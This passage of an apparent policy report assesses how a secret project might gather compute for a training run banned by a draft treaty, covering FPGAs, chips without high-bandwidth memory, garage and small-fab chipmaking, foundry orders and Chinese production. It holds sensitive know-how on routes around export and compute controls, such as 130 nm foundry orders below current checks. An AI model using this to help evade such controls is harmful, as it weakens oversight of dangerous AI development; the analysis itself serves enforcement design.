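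The last two energy figures are upper limits based on the cards' maximum power. They leave out the host computers, and the models differ in size and precision, so the rows are not a ranking.

These speeds are fast enough for conversation. Comparisons with GPUs are harder to interpret because many FPGA papers use GPUs with slow software. The FlexLLM card beats an A100 by 29% when the GPU runs the model at 16 bits with standard software. *SpeedLLM* (2025) says the card costs about $8,000 and the A100 about $17,000, so the card seems to be better value in this comparison. But He and colleagues found that an A100 with optimised software runs a 7-billion-parameter model 2 to 6.4 times as fast as earlier leading FPGA designs, with similar or better energy efficiency.

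Their own design runs a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a V80. It generates text about 10% faster than an A100 with 4-bit software and uses at most about a third of the energy. The speed advantage may not last as models grow. They project that their design would run a 32-billion-parameter model at 0.8 times the speed of a 4-bit A100.

Yang and colleagues compare their card with Nvidia's A40, an older data-centre GPU. On short texts, the A40 is 2.7 times as fast on average but uses 1.75 times as much energy per token. On texts of about 16,000 tokens, it is 4.2 times as fast and uses 18% more energy per token.

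FPGAs are particularly slow at reading a prompt, because a model processes all the prompt's tokens together. *HyCoInfer* (2026) cites FlightLLM, a U280 design that generates each token about as quickly as an A100 but takes nearly 30 times as long to produce the first one. Ma and colleagues leave prompt reading to GPUs, so their FPGA cards could not run a complete service alone.

FPGAs can also speed up GPUs that a project already has. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a combined GPU-FPGA system that runs 1.04 to 2.2 times as fast because the FPGA handles some of the memory-related work. This might let a small hidden stock of GPUs do more, at least for running models.

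An RTX 5090 gaming card has as much memory as a V80 FPGA card and about twice the bandwidth, for roughly a quarter of the price. A project would choose FPGAs only if GPUs were very hard to get.

### Has anyone trained a large model on FPGAs?

No published FPGA system has trained anything close to a useful language model. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) describes what it calls the first FPGA accelerator for training transformers. It trained models of 37 to 94 megabytes on a small dataset of airline enquiries. At four bytes per parameter, the largest had around 23 million parameters before compression, about 1/3,900 of the 90 billion in a model suited to a 10²⁴ FLOP training run.

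*NeuronFabric* (2026) targets an even smaller model, with 334,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Its designers chose that size so that all the training data for each parameter would fit in the chip's own memory. They had not yet run it on an FPGA.

Larger runs are possible in principle but would be very slow. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 90-billion-parameter model would fit in the memory of 45 V80s. Together, those cards would do 240 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of the H100's rate, so they would need well over a century to complete the run.

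### How much training capacity do FPGAs represent?

Converting the industry's revenue into cards gives an upper limit. AMD's embedded division, which sells most of its FPGAs, had revenue of about $3.6 billion in 2024. Altera, the second-largest maker, had about $1.5 billion and Lattice about $0.5 billion. With smaller makers and AMD's sales to data centres, the total might be $7 billion a year, which would buy 737,000 V80s at list price.

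Most FPGA revenue comes from smaller parts and from products with no use for AI. Makers don't publish the share from large devices, so the table assumes a quarter. It also uses three estimates of one card's performance. The second assumes a higher clock speed of 600 megahertz and two multiplications in each DSP slice, as Yang and colleagues manage to fit for some number formats. The third assumes that a V80 could match the 60 trillion low-precision operations per second that Ma and colleagues get from a U250, and compares this with the H100's 8-bit rate.

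| Assumed performance | Cards per H100 | H100-equivalents a year, all revenue | H100-equivalents a year, large devices | Cost of matching 384 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rate at 250 MHz | 187 | 3,900 | 1,000 | $680 million |
| 16-bit rate with faster clock and packing | 38 | 19,000 | 4,900 | $140 million |
| Low-precision rate | 33 | 22,000 | 5,600 | $120 million |

The real figure is probably near or below the lowest estimate. The second row leaves out the extra logic needed to add up the products, and the third holds only if training works at very low precision. That is conceivable, since Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic in 2025, but nobody has done it on FPGAs.

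At the 2026 rate, manufacturers ship as much computing capacity in AI chips every one to six hours as the whole FPGA industry produces in a year. Even so, ten years of large-FPGA sales would add up to 56,000 H100-equivalents at the highest estimate, and 384 would be enough to complete a prohibited run in a month. However, these FPGAs are spread among thousands of customers, and many are soldered into working equipment.

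A project would need 13,000 to 72,000 V80s, which would cost the equivalent of 2% to 10% of the FPGA industry's annual revenue and draw 2.4 to 13.6 megawatts of power. The same capacity in H100s would cost around $10 million to $12 million. Anyone able to buy that many FPGAs could probably find smuggled GPUs for less. If the treaty body counted FPGAs as AI chips, 41 V80s would have enough memory to qualify as a covered cluster under the draft's limits, though their combined speed would be about a fifth of one H100's.

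### Engineering effort

GPUs are much easier to program than FPGAs, because Nvidia and others supply software that runs most models on GPUs with few changes. To run a model on an FPGA, engineers have to design the circuit as well as the program. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies turning a model into a working circuit as the main difficulty.

Programming FPGAs to run language models is getting easier. FlexLLM provides reusable building blocks, and its designers estimate that their design for a 1-billion-parameter model took about 600 lines of code and four weeks of one person's time. Adding low-precision arithmetic took another 200 lines and one week. These estimates assume the library already exists, and the resulting design can run a model but not train one. Training needs circuits for calculating and applying corrections to the model's weights, and a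 large training run also needs fast links between thousands of cards.

Even correct code can be hard to lay out on the chip. Yang and colleagues had to halve the width of one processing unit because the software could not route all its wires. Each attempt at a large design often takes hours to compile.

Skilled circuit design can make an FPGA much faster. FlightLLM achieved 5.7 trillion operations per second on a U280, less than a quarter of the chip's advertised peak. Ma and colleagues achieved ten times FlightLLM's rate on a U250 by arranging their circuits around the chip's physical layout.

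AI systems that write hardware code could give more people access to this skill, because they can draft circuits, write tests, interpret errors and keep trying layouts overnight. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that an AI tool had reduced one chip-design job from ten months' work by eight people to one night. That job was adapting standard circuits to a new process node, so it shows only what automation can do for a well-defined task. A shortage of FPGA engineers is therefore a weak safeguard. The number of DSP slices is a stronger safeguard because better code can use them more fully but cannot add any.

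### Makers, export rules and design tools

AMD and Altera make most of the world's large FPGAs, and both depend on advanced chip factories. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures AMD's, including the U280 at 16 nm and the V80 at 7 nm. A government could therefore trace new large devices through a few companies, although distributors and equipment makers would complicate the records.

Chinese FPGA suppliers include Gowin, Anlogic, Pango and Fudan Microelectronics. They mostly sell small and medium-sized devices. Their larger ones have generally used 28 nm processes, comparable to American products of the early 2010s. China also makes dedicated AI chips, which would be a better choice for a large project there.

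American export rules already have a class for large FPGAs, meaning those with more than 700 digital input and output connections, or with high-speed links that can send at least 500 gigabits per second in total. These limits measure how well a chip communicates, so they are a poor guide to AI performance. The separate class for AI chips includes FPGAs by name, but it uses a score that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each value. A V80 scores 200 by He and colleagues' 8-bit figures, compared with nearly 16,000 for an H100 and a threshold of 4,800 for the most tightly controlled chips. That gap is consistent with the low training capacity estimated above, so leaving the V80 out is probably right.

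Design software is a possible point of control, because engineers still need AMD's own software for chips such as the V80. AMD could refuse new licences to suspicious customers, but an installed copy might keep working offline. Open-source tools such as Yosys and nextpnr can take a design from code to bitstream for some small Lattice chips, and volunteers have worked out much of the file format of older AMD devices.

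### AI chips without high-bandwidth memory

A rule that defined AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would miss some important ones, several of which are much better at training than FPGAs. Such a rule is still appealing because almost every leading AI chip uses HBM and three companies make nearly all of it.

Graphics memory is the most common alternative to HBM. The A40 that outpaced Yang and colleagues' FPGA card uses it, as do Nvidia's gaming cards. The L40S, a data-centre GPU from 2023, has 48 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 37% of an H100's 16-bit speed. Exceeding the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would take 44 L40S cards, or about 3,000 V80s. Slower memory limits these GPUs less in training than in generating text for one user, because training does more arithmetic with each byte. Slow links between the cards are often the bigger problem.

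Other companies put the memory on the processor itself. The first chip from the American company Groq had 230 megabytes of this memory, which it could read extremely fast. LIMINAL calculates that a system serving the largest open models it studied needs at least 629 gigabytes, which would take more than 2,700 of these chips. Such chips suit fast text generation better than training, but the industry now takes them seriously, since Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license Groq's technology.

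Cerebras, another American company, makes processors the size of a dinner plate, with tens of gigabytes of on-chip memory. In 2023 it used 16 of its machines to train a language model with 13 billion parameters, using about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the draft's threshold for a prohibited run, but well beyond anything FPGAs have done.

A threshold on memory bandwidth has a similar weakness. Since January 2026 the United States has considered exports to China case by case for chips below set limits on both arithmetic score and the bandwidth of separate memory chips. A processor with all its memory on board scores zero on the second measure, however fast it is, so only the arithmetic limit constrains it. The draft treaty mostly avoids this problem because its limits on speed and total memory apply to any kind of memory. At 16-bit precision, about 85 of Groq's first chips would exceed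 the treaty's speed limit with less than 20 gigabytes of memory in total.

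## Could individuals or small workshops make their own AI chips?

Hobbyists and small laboratories have made working chips, but the largest documented ones have at most a few thousand transistors, the switches that make up a processor, while an H100 AI chip has 80 billion. Even on generous assumptions, a small production line would need at least a year to match one H100, so home-made AI chips are not a serious gap in a ban. A commercial foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, could produce far more, even with technology from the early 2000s.

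### What making a chip takes

Chip-makers build up patterned layers on a thin disc of silicon. For a simple chip, the work goes like this:

1. *Wafer.* A specialist company grows a large silicon crystal, slices it into discs and polishes them. Small laboratories buy theirs.
2. *Lithography.* The chip-maker coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and projects a pattern onto it. A developing fluid washes away the exposed parts. Small laboratories can do this for features a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide.
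3. *Etching.* Acid or an electrically charged gas removes material where the photoresist has gone. This needs only modest equipment.
4. *Doping.* Atoms of phosphorus or boron change how parts of the silicon conduct. Small laboratories bake them in with a furnace, while factories shoot them in, which gives finer control.
5. *Metal layers.* Thin metal wiring connects the transistors. Small laboratories can add one or two layers, but an H100 has more than a dozen.
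6. *Packaging.* The chip-maker cuts up the wafer and wires each chip into a case. An H100 also needs high-bandwidth memory mounted beside the processor, which is beyond a small laboratory.
7. *Testing.* Someone checks the circuits with electrical probes. By hand, this is tedious even for 100 transistors.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for each layer, and each new pattern has to line up with those below it. A Stanford University teaching process described in the *EE412 Project Report* uses six patterns, while an advanced processor needs dozens.

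### Chips from a garage

*Second IC* describes the chips that Sam Zeloof, an American, made at home as a student. The first, in 2018, had six transistors. Making it took four patterns and 66 operations over about twelve hours, according to Hackaday's *More details on that first home made lithographically produced IC* (2018). His second design, the Z2, followed in 2021 and has 100 transistors on 2.4 square millimetres. Their gates, the parts that switch them on and off, are 10 micrometres (µm) long, the same as on Intel's first processor, from 1971.

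*Etching PCBs* explains that the often-quoted figure of 1,200 transistors on one piece of silicon is the total for twelve copies of the same 100-transistor test array. The arrays can't run a program, and an H100 has 67 million times as many transistors as the whole piece and 800 million times as many as one array.

Larger circuits are much harder to make because one bad transistor can ruin the whole circuit. Zeloof had made 15 Z2 chips and knew that at least one worked fully and at least two others were about 80% functional, but he had no proper yield data. If half of his 100-transistor chips worked, a circuit twelve times as large would work about once in 4,000 attempts (0.5¹²).

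Zeloof also relied on industry for some of the hardest parts. He paid $45 on eBay for 25 surplus wafers that already had the delicate insulating layer the gates need. Electropages' *Sam Zeloof’s 1000 transistor DIY chip* (2021) adds that he needed a donated machine to attach the connecting wires.

Hacker Fab, a student project that began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, publishes plans for equipment of this kind. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes a lithography machine built around a video projector for about $3,000. A comparable commercial machine costs at least $100,000. The $3,000 machine prints 2 µm lines, and students have used it to make transistors with 5 µm gates. Each exposure takes eight seconds and covers 0.6 square millimetres. Even if the machine could print 1 µm features,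 patterning one layer of 80 billion transistors at the density of a 1989 processor would take nearly five years of continuous exposures.

### Small factories and university laboratories

Japan's Minimal Fab is a set of chip-making machines, each about the size of a drinks vending machine. Each machine processes one 12.5-millimetre wafer at a time, in one minute, without a cleanroom, according to *Minimal Fab* by AIST, the national research institute that led the system's development. An engineer at JAXA, the Japanese space agency, used it to make a working chip with around 1,000 transistors and two layers of wiring, according to the agency's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019).

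The machines' seller repeated this in 2021. Yokogawa's *Outils Pour Semi-Conducteurs Destinés au Prototypage et à la Production* reports that all of the roughly 1,000 transistors worked after packaging, a far better result than Zeloof's. By 2024, Hamamoto, Ura and colleagues had reported a working circuit of 1,000 logic gates, or perhaps 4,000 transistors, in *Fabrication of minimal Open PDK and Application to OPamp*. That is slow growth for five years of work by well-equipped professionals.

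Zeloof has gone into business with the chip architect Jim Keller. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that their company, Atomic Semi, became Fab2 in 2026 and plans to mass-produce complete small factories. It also reports that Zeloof made features of about 300 nanometres (nm; 1,000 to a micrometre) in his garage, but the working chips he has described have much coarser features. Fab2 draws its patterns with an electron beam, which can produce a prototype within hours but is too slow for large volumes.

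Many universities have electron-beam machines. University of Alberta nanoFAB's *RAITH150 Two EBL System* lists a resolution below 10 nm, which is fine enough for an H100. But it specifies alignment between layers only to within 40 nm, and the finest wires on an H100 repeat about every 30 nm, so many connections between layers could miss.

The beam also has to draw every shape in turn. A typical film needs about 100 microcoulombs of electric charge per square centimetre, and a fine beam carries around 1 nanoampere. If the pattern covers half of an H100's 8.1 square centimetres:

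- 4.07 cm² × 100 µC/cm² ÷ 1 nA ≈ 407,000 seconds, or 4.7 days per layer

A single chip with sixty layers would take about nine months. Other people would probably notice someone using a shared machine for that long. Nearly 1,400 people used Stanford's shared laboratories in 2023, according to Northwest AI Hub's *Stanford University fab resources*.

The table compares these routes. The Hacker Fab total comes from the University of Waterloo's Hacker Fab group. For the Minimal Fab, SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives the price, and the trade journal Nanoindustry gives the feature size.

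| Route | Feature size | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeloof's garage | 10 µm | 15 chips reported | No total published |
| Hacker Fab | 5 µm gates | 0.6 mm² every 8 seconds, per layer | $3,000 for the lithography machine, $100,000 for Carnegie Mellon's project |
| Minimal Fab | 0.5 µm at best with light | One 12.5 mm wafer a minute in each machine | From $5.8 million |
| University electron beam | Below 10 nm | About 1 cm² a day, per layer | Shared facility |

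### How much silicon would match one H100?

At the Z2's density, 80 billion transistors would cover 1,900 square metres, more than a quarter of a football pitch. They would also switch far more slowly than an H100's, so matching its speed would take many more of them. A rough estimate treats the work a chip does as proportional to its number of transistors multiplied by its clock speed:

- silicon area = 80 billion ÷ transistors per mm² × (1.7 GHz ÷ clock speed)

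The table applies this to well-documented chips from three periods. Its power figures are based on assumed draws of about half a watt for the 4004, 3 watts for the 486 and 80 watts for the GeForce.

| Process | Reference chip | Transistors per mm² | Clock speed | Silicon to match one H100 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | Intel 4004, 1971 | 190 | 0.74 MHz | 1 km² | 40 GW |
| 1 µm | Intel 486, 1989 | 6,900 | 25 MHz | 780 m² | 14 MW |
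| 130 nm | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra, 2004 | 770,000 | 400 MHz | 0.44 m² | 120 kW |
| 4 nm | Nvidia H100, 2022 | 98 million | 1.7 GHz | 0.0008 m² | 0.7 kW |

These figures leave out memory and the links between chips. They also assume the older chips would use their transistors as productively as an H100 does. A chip designed only for low-precision multiplication could need several times less silicon, and in the best case perhaps a tenth of the electricity.

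Building an H100-equivalent at 10 µm would be completely impractical. It would take a tenth of the world's annual silicon production, which is 9.5 square kilometres according to slides from Aalto University. The 40 gigawatts it would need is several times what all the AI chips sold by late 2025 draw. Zeloof's transistors run at about 3 volts instead of the 4004's 15, which might cut the power by a factor of 25, but that would still leave more than a gigawatt.

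Minimal Fab comes closer in theory. At one wafer a minute, day and night, it would process about 500,000 wafers a year, or 60 square metres of silicon. Making one H100-equivalent would take 13 years at 1 µm, or about a year with the density and clock speed of a 1994 Pentium, which Intel made at 0.6 µm. But a Pentium has 3.3 million transistors, hundreds of times more than Minimal Fab's largest documented circuit. Each wafer also has to pass through the lithography machine once per layer, so one production line would be much slower than one wafer a minute.

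The estimate for 130 nm is far less reassuring, because about 14 wafers, each 200 millimetres across, would supply enough silicon to match an H100. Those wafers would yield about 1,500 chips, which would use about $84,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly three times the price of an H100 in 2024. A legal business would never choose these chips, but a secret project without access to better ones might.

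### Having a foundry make the chip

No garage can work at 130 nm, but many commercial foundries can, and they make chips from designs that customers send them. Designers need a *process design kit*, a set of files describing which shapes the factory can make and how the resulting transistors behave. Foundries usually keep these kits confidential, but openly published ones exist for 130 nm processes at the American company SkyWater and the German research institute IHP, and for a 180 nm process at GlobalFoundries. Researchers have also published a kit for an imaginary 7 nm process, which is useful for teaching, but no factory can manufacture the designs made with it.

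Small customers usually join a *shared production run*, in which a foundry puts many designs on the same wafers and splits the cost of the masks, the plates that hold the patterns. Japan's particle-physics laboratory KEK organises about two such runs a year at 0.2 µm (200 nm) for academics anywhere in the world. According to NY CREATES's *Infrastructure and Capabilities*, a research centre in New York State has equipment for developing 5 nm technology but makes customers' designs at 65 nm. TSMC also organises shared runs for approved customers on its most advanced processes, including 3 nm.

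Tiny Tapeout, a service for students and hobbyists, divides a chip into tiles that each hold about 1,000 logic gates. Matching an H100 at 130 nm would take around 27 million tiles. Access can also end suddenly. Tiny Tapeout's *Customer FAQs* (2025) describes how its partner Efabless unexpectedly shut down. Most designs from three runs moved to IHP, on the condition that the finished chips were only loaned out, and only to the European Union and Switzerland.

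Shared runs are therefore good for testing a design, but they typically return only dozens or hundreds of chips, so a secret project would then have to place a large order of its own. Matching the 384 H100s that could complete a prohibited training run in a month would take about 5,400 wafers at 130 nm. According to Aalto University's figures, a typical factory in 2000 processed that many in eight days. At around $1,000 each, the wafers would cost less than the H100s.

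Getting the silicon would thus be easier than the rest of the project, which would have to package and connect some 590,000 chips, add memory, and supply 46 megawatts of electricity, or perhaps 5 with a very lean design. Finer manufacturing processes would make all of this easier. At 7 nm, an ordinary foundry customer could order a proper AI chip.

The foundry is well placed to spot such an order because it receives a file with every shape on every layer of the chip, which its software already checks for manufacturing errors. The file also shows the chip's size, approximate number of transistors and amount of memory, and whether the design repeats the same multiplier thousands of times. As with FPGA designs, multipliers alone prove little, so the number of wafers, the type of packaging and the buyer's identity may reveal more than the layout.

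A foundry can still be deceived about the buyer. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after analysts found a TSMC-made chip matching Sophgo's inside one of Huawei's AI processors. American export rules have since required foundries to look more closely at chips with 30 billion or more transistors, but only those made at 16 nm or below, so an order at 130 nm would not trigger that check.

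### Cheaper lithography and AI process engineers

Cheap lithography machines are improving. Gonzalez and colleagues think theirs could reach features below 1 µm, and about ten years ago Minimal Fab's developers planned an electron-beam machine with 100 nm resolution. But finer features don't remove the limit on speed. The American company InchFab sells factories the size of shipping containers for $5 million to $15 million. Its founder, Mitchell Hsing, told IEEE Spectrum that lithography remains the company's main limitation, according to TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'*.

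The start-up Substrate is developing X-ray lithography, which might eventually lower the cost of printing very fine patterns on chips. TechInsights' *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* describes the company's work as part of one process step among thousands, and estimates that the next opening for new machines in large factories will come in 2030. A workshop would have to wait longer because it would also need the other steps.

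AI could help sooner with process engineering, the long trial and error of finding temperatures, doses and timings that produce working chips. Minimal Fab already stores its procedures as software, so a circuit designer at JAXA was able to operate it without special manufacturing skills. A capable AI system might suggest experiments, read microscope images and trace the cause of defects. That could greatly raise yields in a laboratory like Zeloof's, where defects limit production more than line width does.

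There is little public evidence that AI can help small workshops make chips. 3DTested's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities powered by Nvidia GPUs* describes small factories with AI software that automates some engineering work, but this is the maker's own claim. The software costs $400,000 to $3 million, and the factories make power switches, which are much simpler than processors. I expect AI to make small laboratories noticeably better within a few years. Without that help, going from a few thousand transistors to the millions in a 1990s processor would take most of a decade, and even then a small factory's output would be tiny. I would revise this estimate if AI also helped workshop owners design and build much faster chip-making machines, and the first sign of that would probably be a change in sales of lithography equipment.

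## Could a country outside the ban make its own AI chips?

China already makes its own AI chips. Huawei, its largest AI chip company, hopes to make about 750,000 of its newest model in 2026, equivalent to about 380,000 H100s. That is around 1% of estimated world sales, but a ban has to stop much smaller quantities. China's entire AI chip industry would be outside the ban unless China joined, in which case the remaining gap would be older factories in non-member countries and secret production.

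### The narrow points in the supply chain

Factories print the finest circuit patterns with *extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography*. A laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, the tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and mirrors focus the light onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. According to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, each has more than 100,000 components and costs $200 million to $300 million, and ASML makes about 70 a year. Nikon and Canon, which once led the lithography market, never managed to build one for sale.

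TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that probably only two or three plants run the 5 nm process used for most AI chips. Buying EUV lithography machines is not enough to catch up, since Samsung and Intel both have them and still trail TSMC.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack a dozen or so thin memory chips and connect them through thousands of tiny vertical holes. If each of 12 layers bonds correctly 95% of the time, only 54% of the stacks work.

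*Advanced packaging* places the processor and its HBM side by side on a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work too, but it's the easiest step to copy because the wiring needs only older lithography.

| Step | Main suppliers | Difficulty of copying | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Extreme | Older lithography with repeated exposures |
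| Advanced logic | TSMC | Very high | A less advanced process with more chips |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | High | Graphics memory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Moderate | Separate cards with slower links |

The substitutes work, though less well. The most important is *immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography*, which uses 193 nm light and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) explains that it prints 28 nm features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with several exposures. TSMC used a 7 nm process without EUV to make Nvidia's A100, which is equivalent to 0.32 H100s.

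A single immersion machine can do a lot of this work. Suppose it exposes 200 wafers an hour, runs half the time, and has to expose each wafer 60 times:

- 200 × 8,760 × 0.5 ÷ 60 ≈ 14,600 finished wafers a year

ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography keeps other countries from making the best chips, but immersion machines can make A100s. If every chip worked, about 14 wafers of A100s would match the computing power of 384 H100s, which could complete a prohibited training run in a month. A ban therefore also has to account for every immersion machine.

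### What China makes under restriction

The United States has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by pressuring the Netherlands. SMIC, China's leading foundry, therefore makes advanced chips with ASML's immersion machines and repeated exposures. Its most advanced process, N+3, falls between 7 nm and 5 nm.

Analysts disagree about whether N+3 can produce large AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and concludes that yields would be too low for much larger data-centre chips. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC is already making Huawei's Ascend 950PR on N+3. Customers received samples in January 2026, and Huawei expected to ship in volume in the second half of the year.

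A standard formula shows why size matters so much. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of chips without any is:

- yield = e^(−*A* × *D*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* the number of defects per unit of area

If 60% of phone chips with an area of 1 square centimetre work, only about 5% of chips six times as large will work (0.6⁶). Designers can raise this share by joining two smaller chips or switching off faulty sections. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2025 that close to 40% of copies of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, worked, up from 20% a year earlier.

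Huawei might be able to make AI chips in large numbers even at a 5% yield. A wafer has room for about 95 chips of 6 square centimetres, so making 750,000 working chips a year at that yield would take roughly 13,000 wafers a month. SMIC reportedly plans to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from about 20,000. TechInsights is probably right that a company selling at market prices would find such yields unattractive, but a government that can't import better chips may pay the extra cost.

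Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000. For 2026, Bloomberg reported a plan to make 600,000 910C chips, before the 950PR became the main product. The table counts a 910C as 0.8 H100s and a 950PR as 0.5, based on their arithmetic speeds.

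| Year | Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kessler | At most 200,000 | At most 160,000 |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Up to 640,000 |
| 2026 | Bloomberg | 600,000 (910C) | 480,000 |
| 2026 | Tom's Hardware | 750,000 (950PR) | 380,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 0.7 million H100-equivalents for all Huawei chips sold by the end of 2025 fits the higher figure better, although it also depends on analysts' shipment estimates. Output in 2025 is a poor test of China's own factories because Huawei was still using processors that TSMC had made before it discovered the deception involving Sophgo, and foreign memory stockpiled before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024. The 2026 figures are a better guide to what China can make alone, but they are production targets rather than actual output.

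### Memory and lithography

*Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (CEIAS, 2026) identifies lithography equipment and memory production as the hardest remaining bottlenecks. CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, planned to introduce HBM3, the generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in the H100, in the first half of 2026, but it had managed only short trial runs, according to Telepolis.pl's *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak*. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, November 2026) still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. Huawei says it uses its own HBM in the 950PR chip but has not named the manufacturer.

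According to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), Chinese companies raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% as the shortage made memory more expensive. The 950PR reads its memory at about half the H100's speed, which slows running models more than training them. Memory will probably limit China's output for several years, but Chinese designers can use slower types of memory that are easier to make.

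The Chinese state-owned company Aishengna has begun mass-producing immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, a source told Reuters in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* gives planned output as about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and says the machines still need testing. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* notes that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025 and that the Chinese ones depend on foreign parts, mainly from Japan. Chinese companies do much better with other equipment. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports strong sales of their machines for etching and depositing thin films.

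The EUV project is at an earlier stage. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters investigation into a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, where a team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025, partly with components from old ASML machines. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it in late 2025. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, gives the same account. The optics are a particular weakness, because Chinese mirrors are still less precise than those the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, publicly confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

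| Forecaster | Milestone for Chinese EUV | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, as reported by Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Ahn Jin-ho, Hanyang University | Machine fit for mass production | Unlikely within ten years |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial-scale machines | Late 2030s |

The forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because a first working chip comes years before mass production. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, starts from ASML's history and also predicts commercial-scale immersion DUV only in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still prove right despite the July news, which ChinaTechNews.com presents as undermining it, because five machines a year are hardly commercial scale. But under a ban the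 earlier milestones matter more, because a secret project would need only one working machine and would not have to make a profit.

### Why China's membership matters so much

If Huawei's suppliers made 380,000 H100-equivalents a year, they would make 384 every nine hours. If China stayed outside the ban, no amount of inspection elsewhere would make up for that. China could make almost 3 million H100-equivalents a year if SMIC reached 100,000 wafers a month, used a quarter of them for chips like the 950PR with a 20% yield, and enough memory was available.

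The coalition would still have some influence. SMIC's ASML machines need spare parts and servicing, and Aishengna needs Japanese components. Cutting these off would hurt China's chip-making, but it would also give China more reason to replace them, and the coalition would lose influence as China succeeded.

Scher and colleagues therefore treat American and Chinese participation as a condition for any workable agreement. If China joined, its factories would be open to inspection, and inspectors would have to cover SMIC, the memory makers, and two additional plants that are dedicated to Huawei and whose ownership Tom's Hardware describes as unclear. China would also have to disclose its classified EUV laboratory. Past smuggling would remain a concern, but inspectors would monitor the supply of new Chinese chips in the same way as everyone else's.

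### Russia and other candidates

Russia's leading chip-maker, Mikron, has a 90 nm process, which the best Western factories reached in about 2004. Russian companies used to have TSMC make their more advanced processors, Baikal and Elbrus, at 28 nm and 16 nm. TSMC stopped making them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2023, the government announced a plan to reach 28 nm by 2027 and 14 nm by 2030. The plan looks badly behind schedule, because in 2025 a centre near Moscow completed a lithography machine for 350 nm features, which were state of the art in the mid-1990s.

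India's Tata group is building a plant with the Taiwanese company PSMC for processes down to 28 nm. Israel has a more advanced plant, but it belongs to Intel. South Korea, Japan, Ireland, Germany and Singapore also have capable plants, which depend on American, Dutch or Japanese equipment. Iran and North Korea have no known commercial production near Mikron's level.

The next table estimates how much silicon it would take to match 384 H100s using each of three manufacturing processes. The first two rows use the same rough method as the estimates for small workshops, and the A100 row uses the chip's actual 16-bit speed.

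| Process | Country | Reference chip | Wafers | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | Russia | Nvidia GeForce 7900 GTX, 2006 | 1,800 (200 mm wide) | 24 MW |
| 28 nm | India, planned | Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan X, 2015 | 55 (300 mm wide) | 1.6 MW |
| 7 nm | China | Nvidia A100, 2020 | 14 (300 mm wide) | 0.5 MW |

These counts assume that every chip works, so a 20% yield would multiply them by five. They also leave out memory and networking. Russia would have to package and connect about 290,000 chips, so buying smuggled GPUs would be far more attractive. At 28 nm the same job would take about 6,500 chips, which a determined government could manage. The draft treaty's definition of an advanced chip begins at 28 nm, and these figures support extending its trade controls at least to that node.

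### The Soviet precedent

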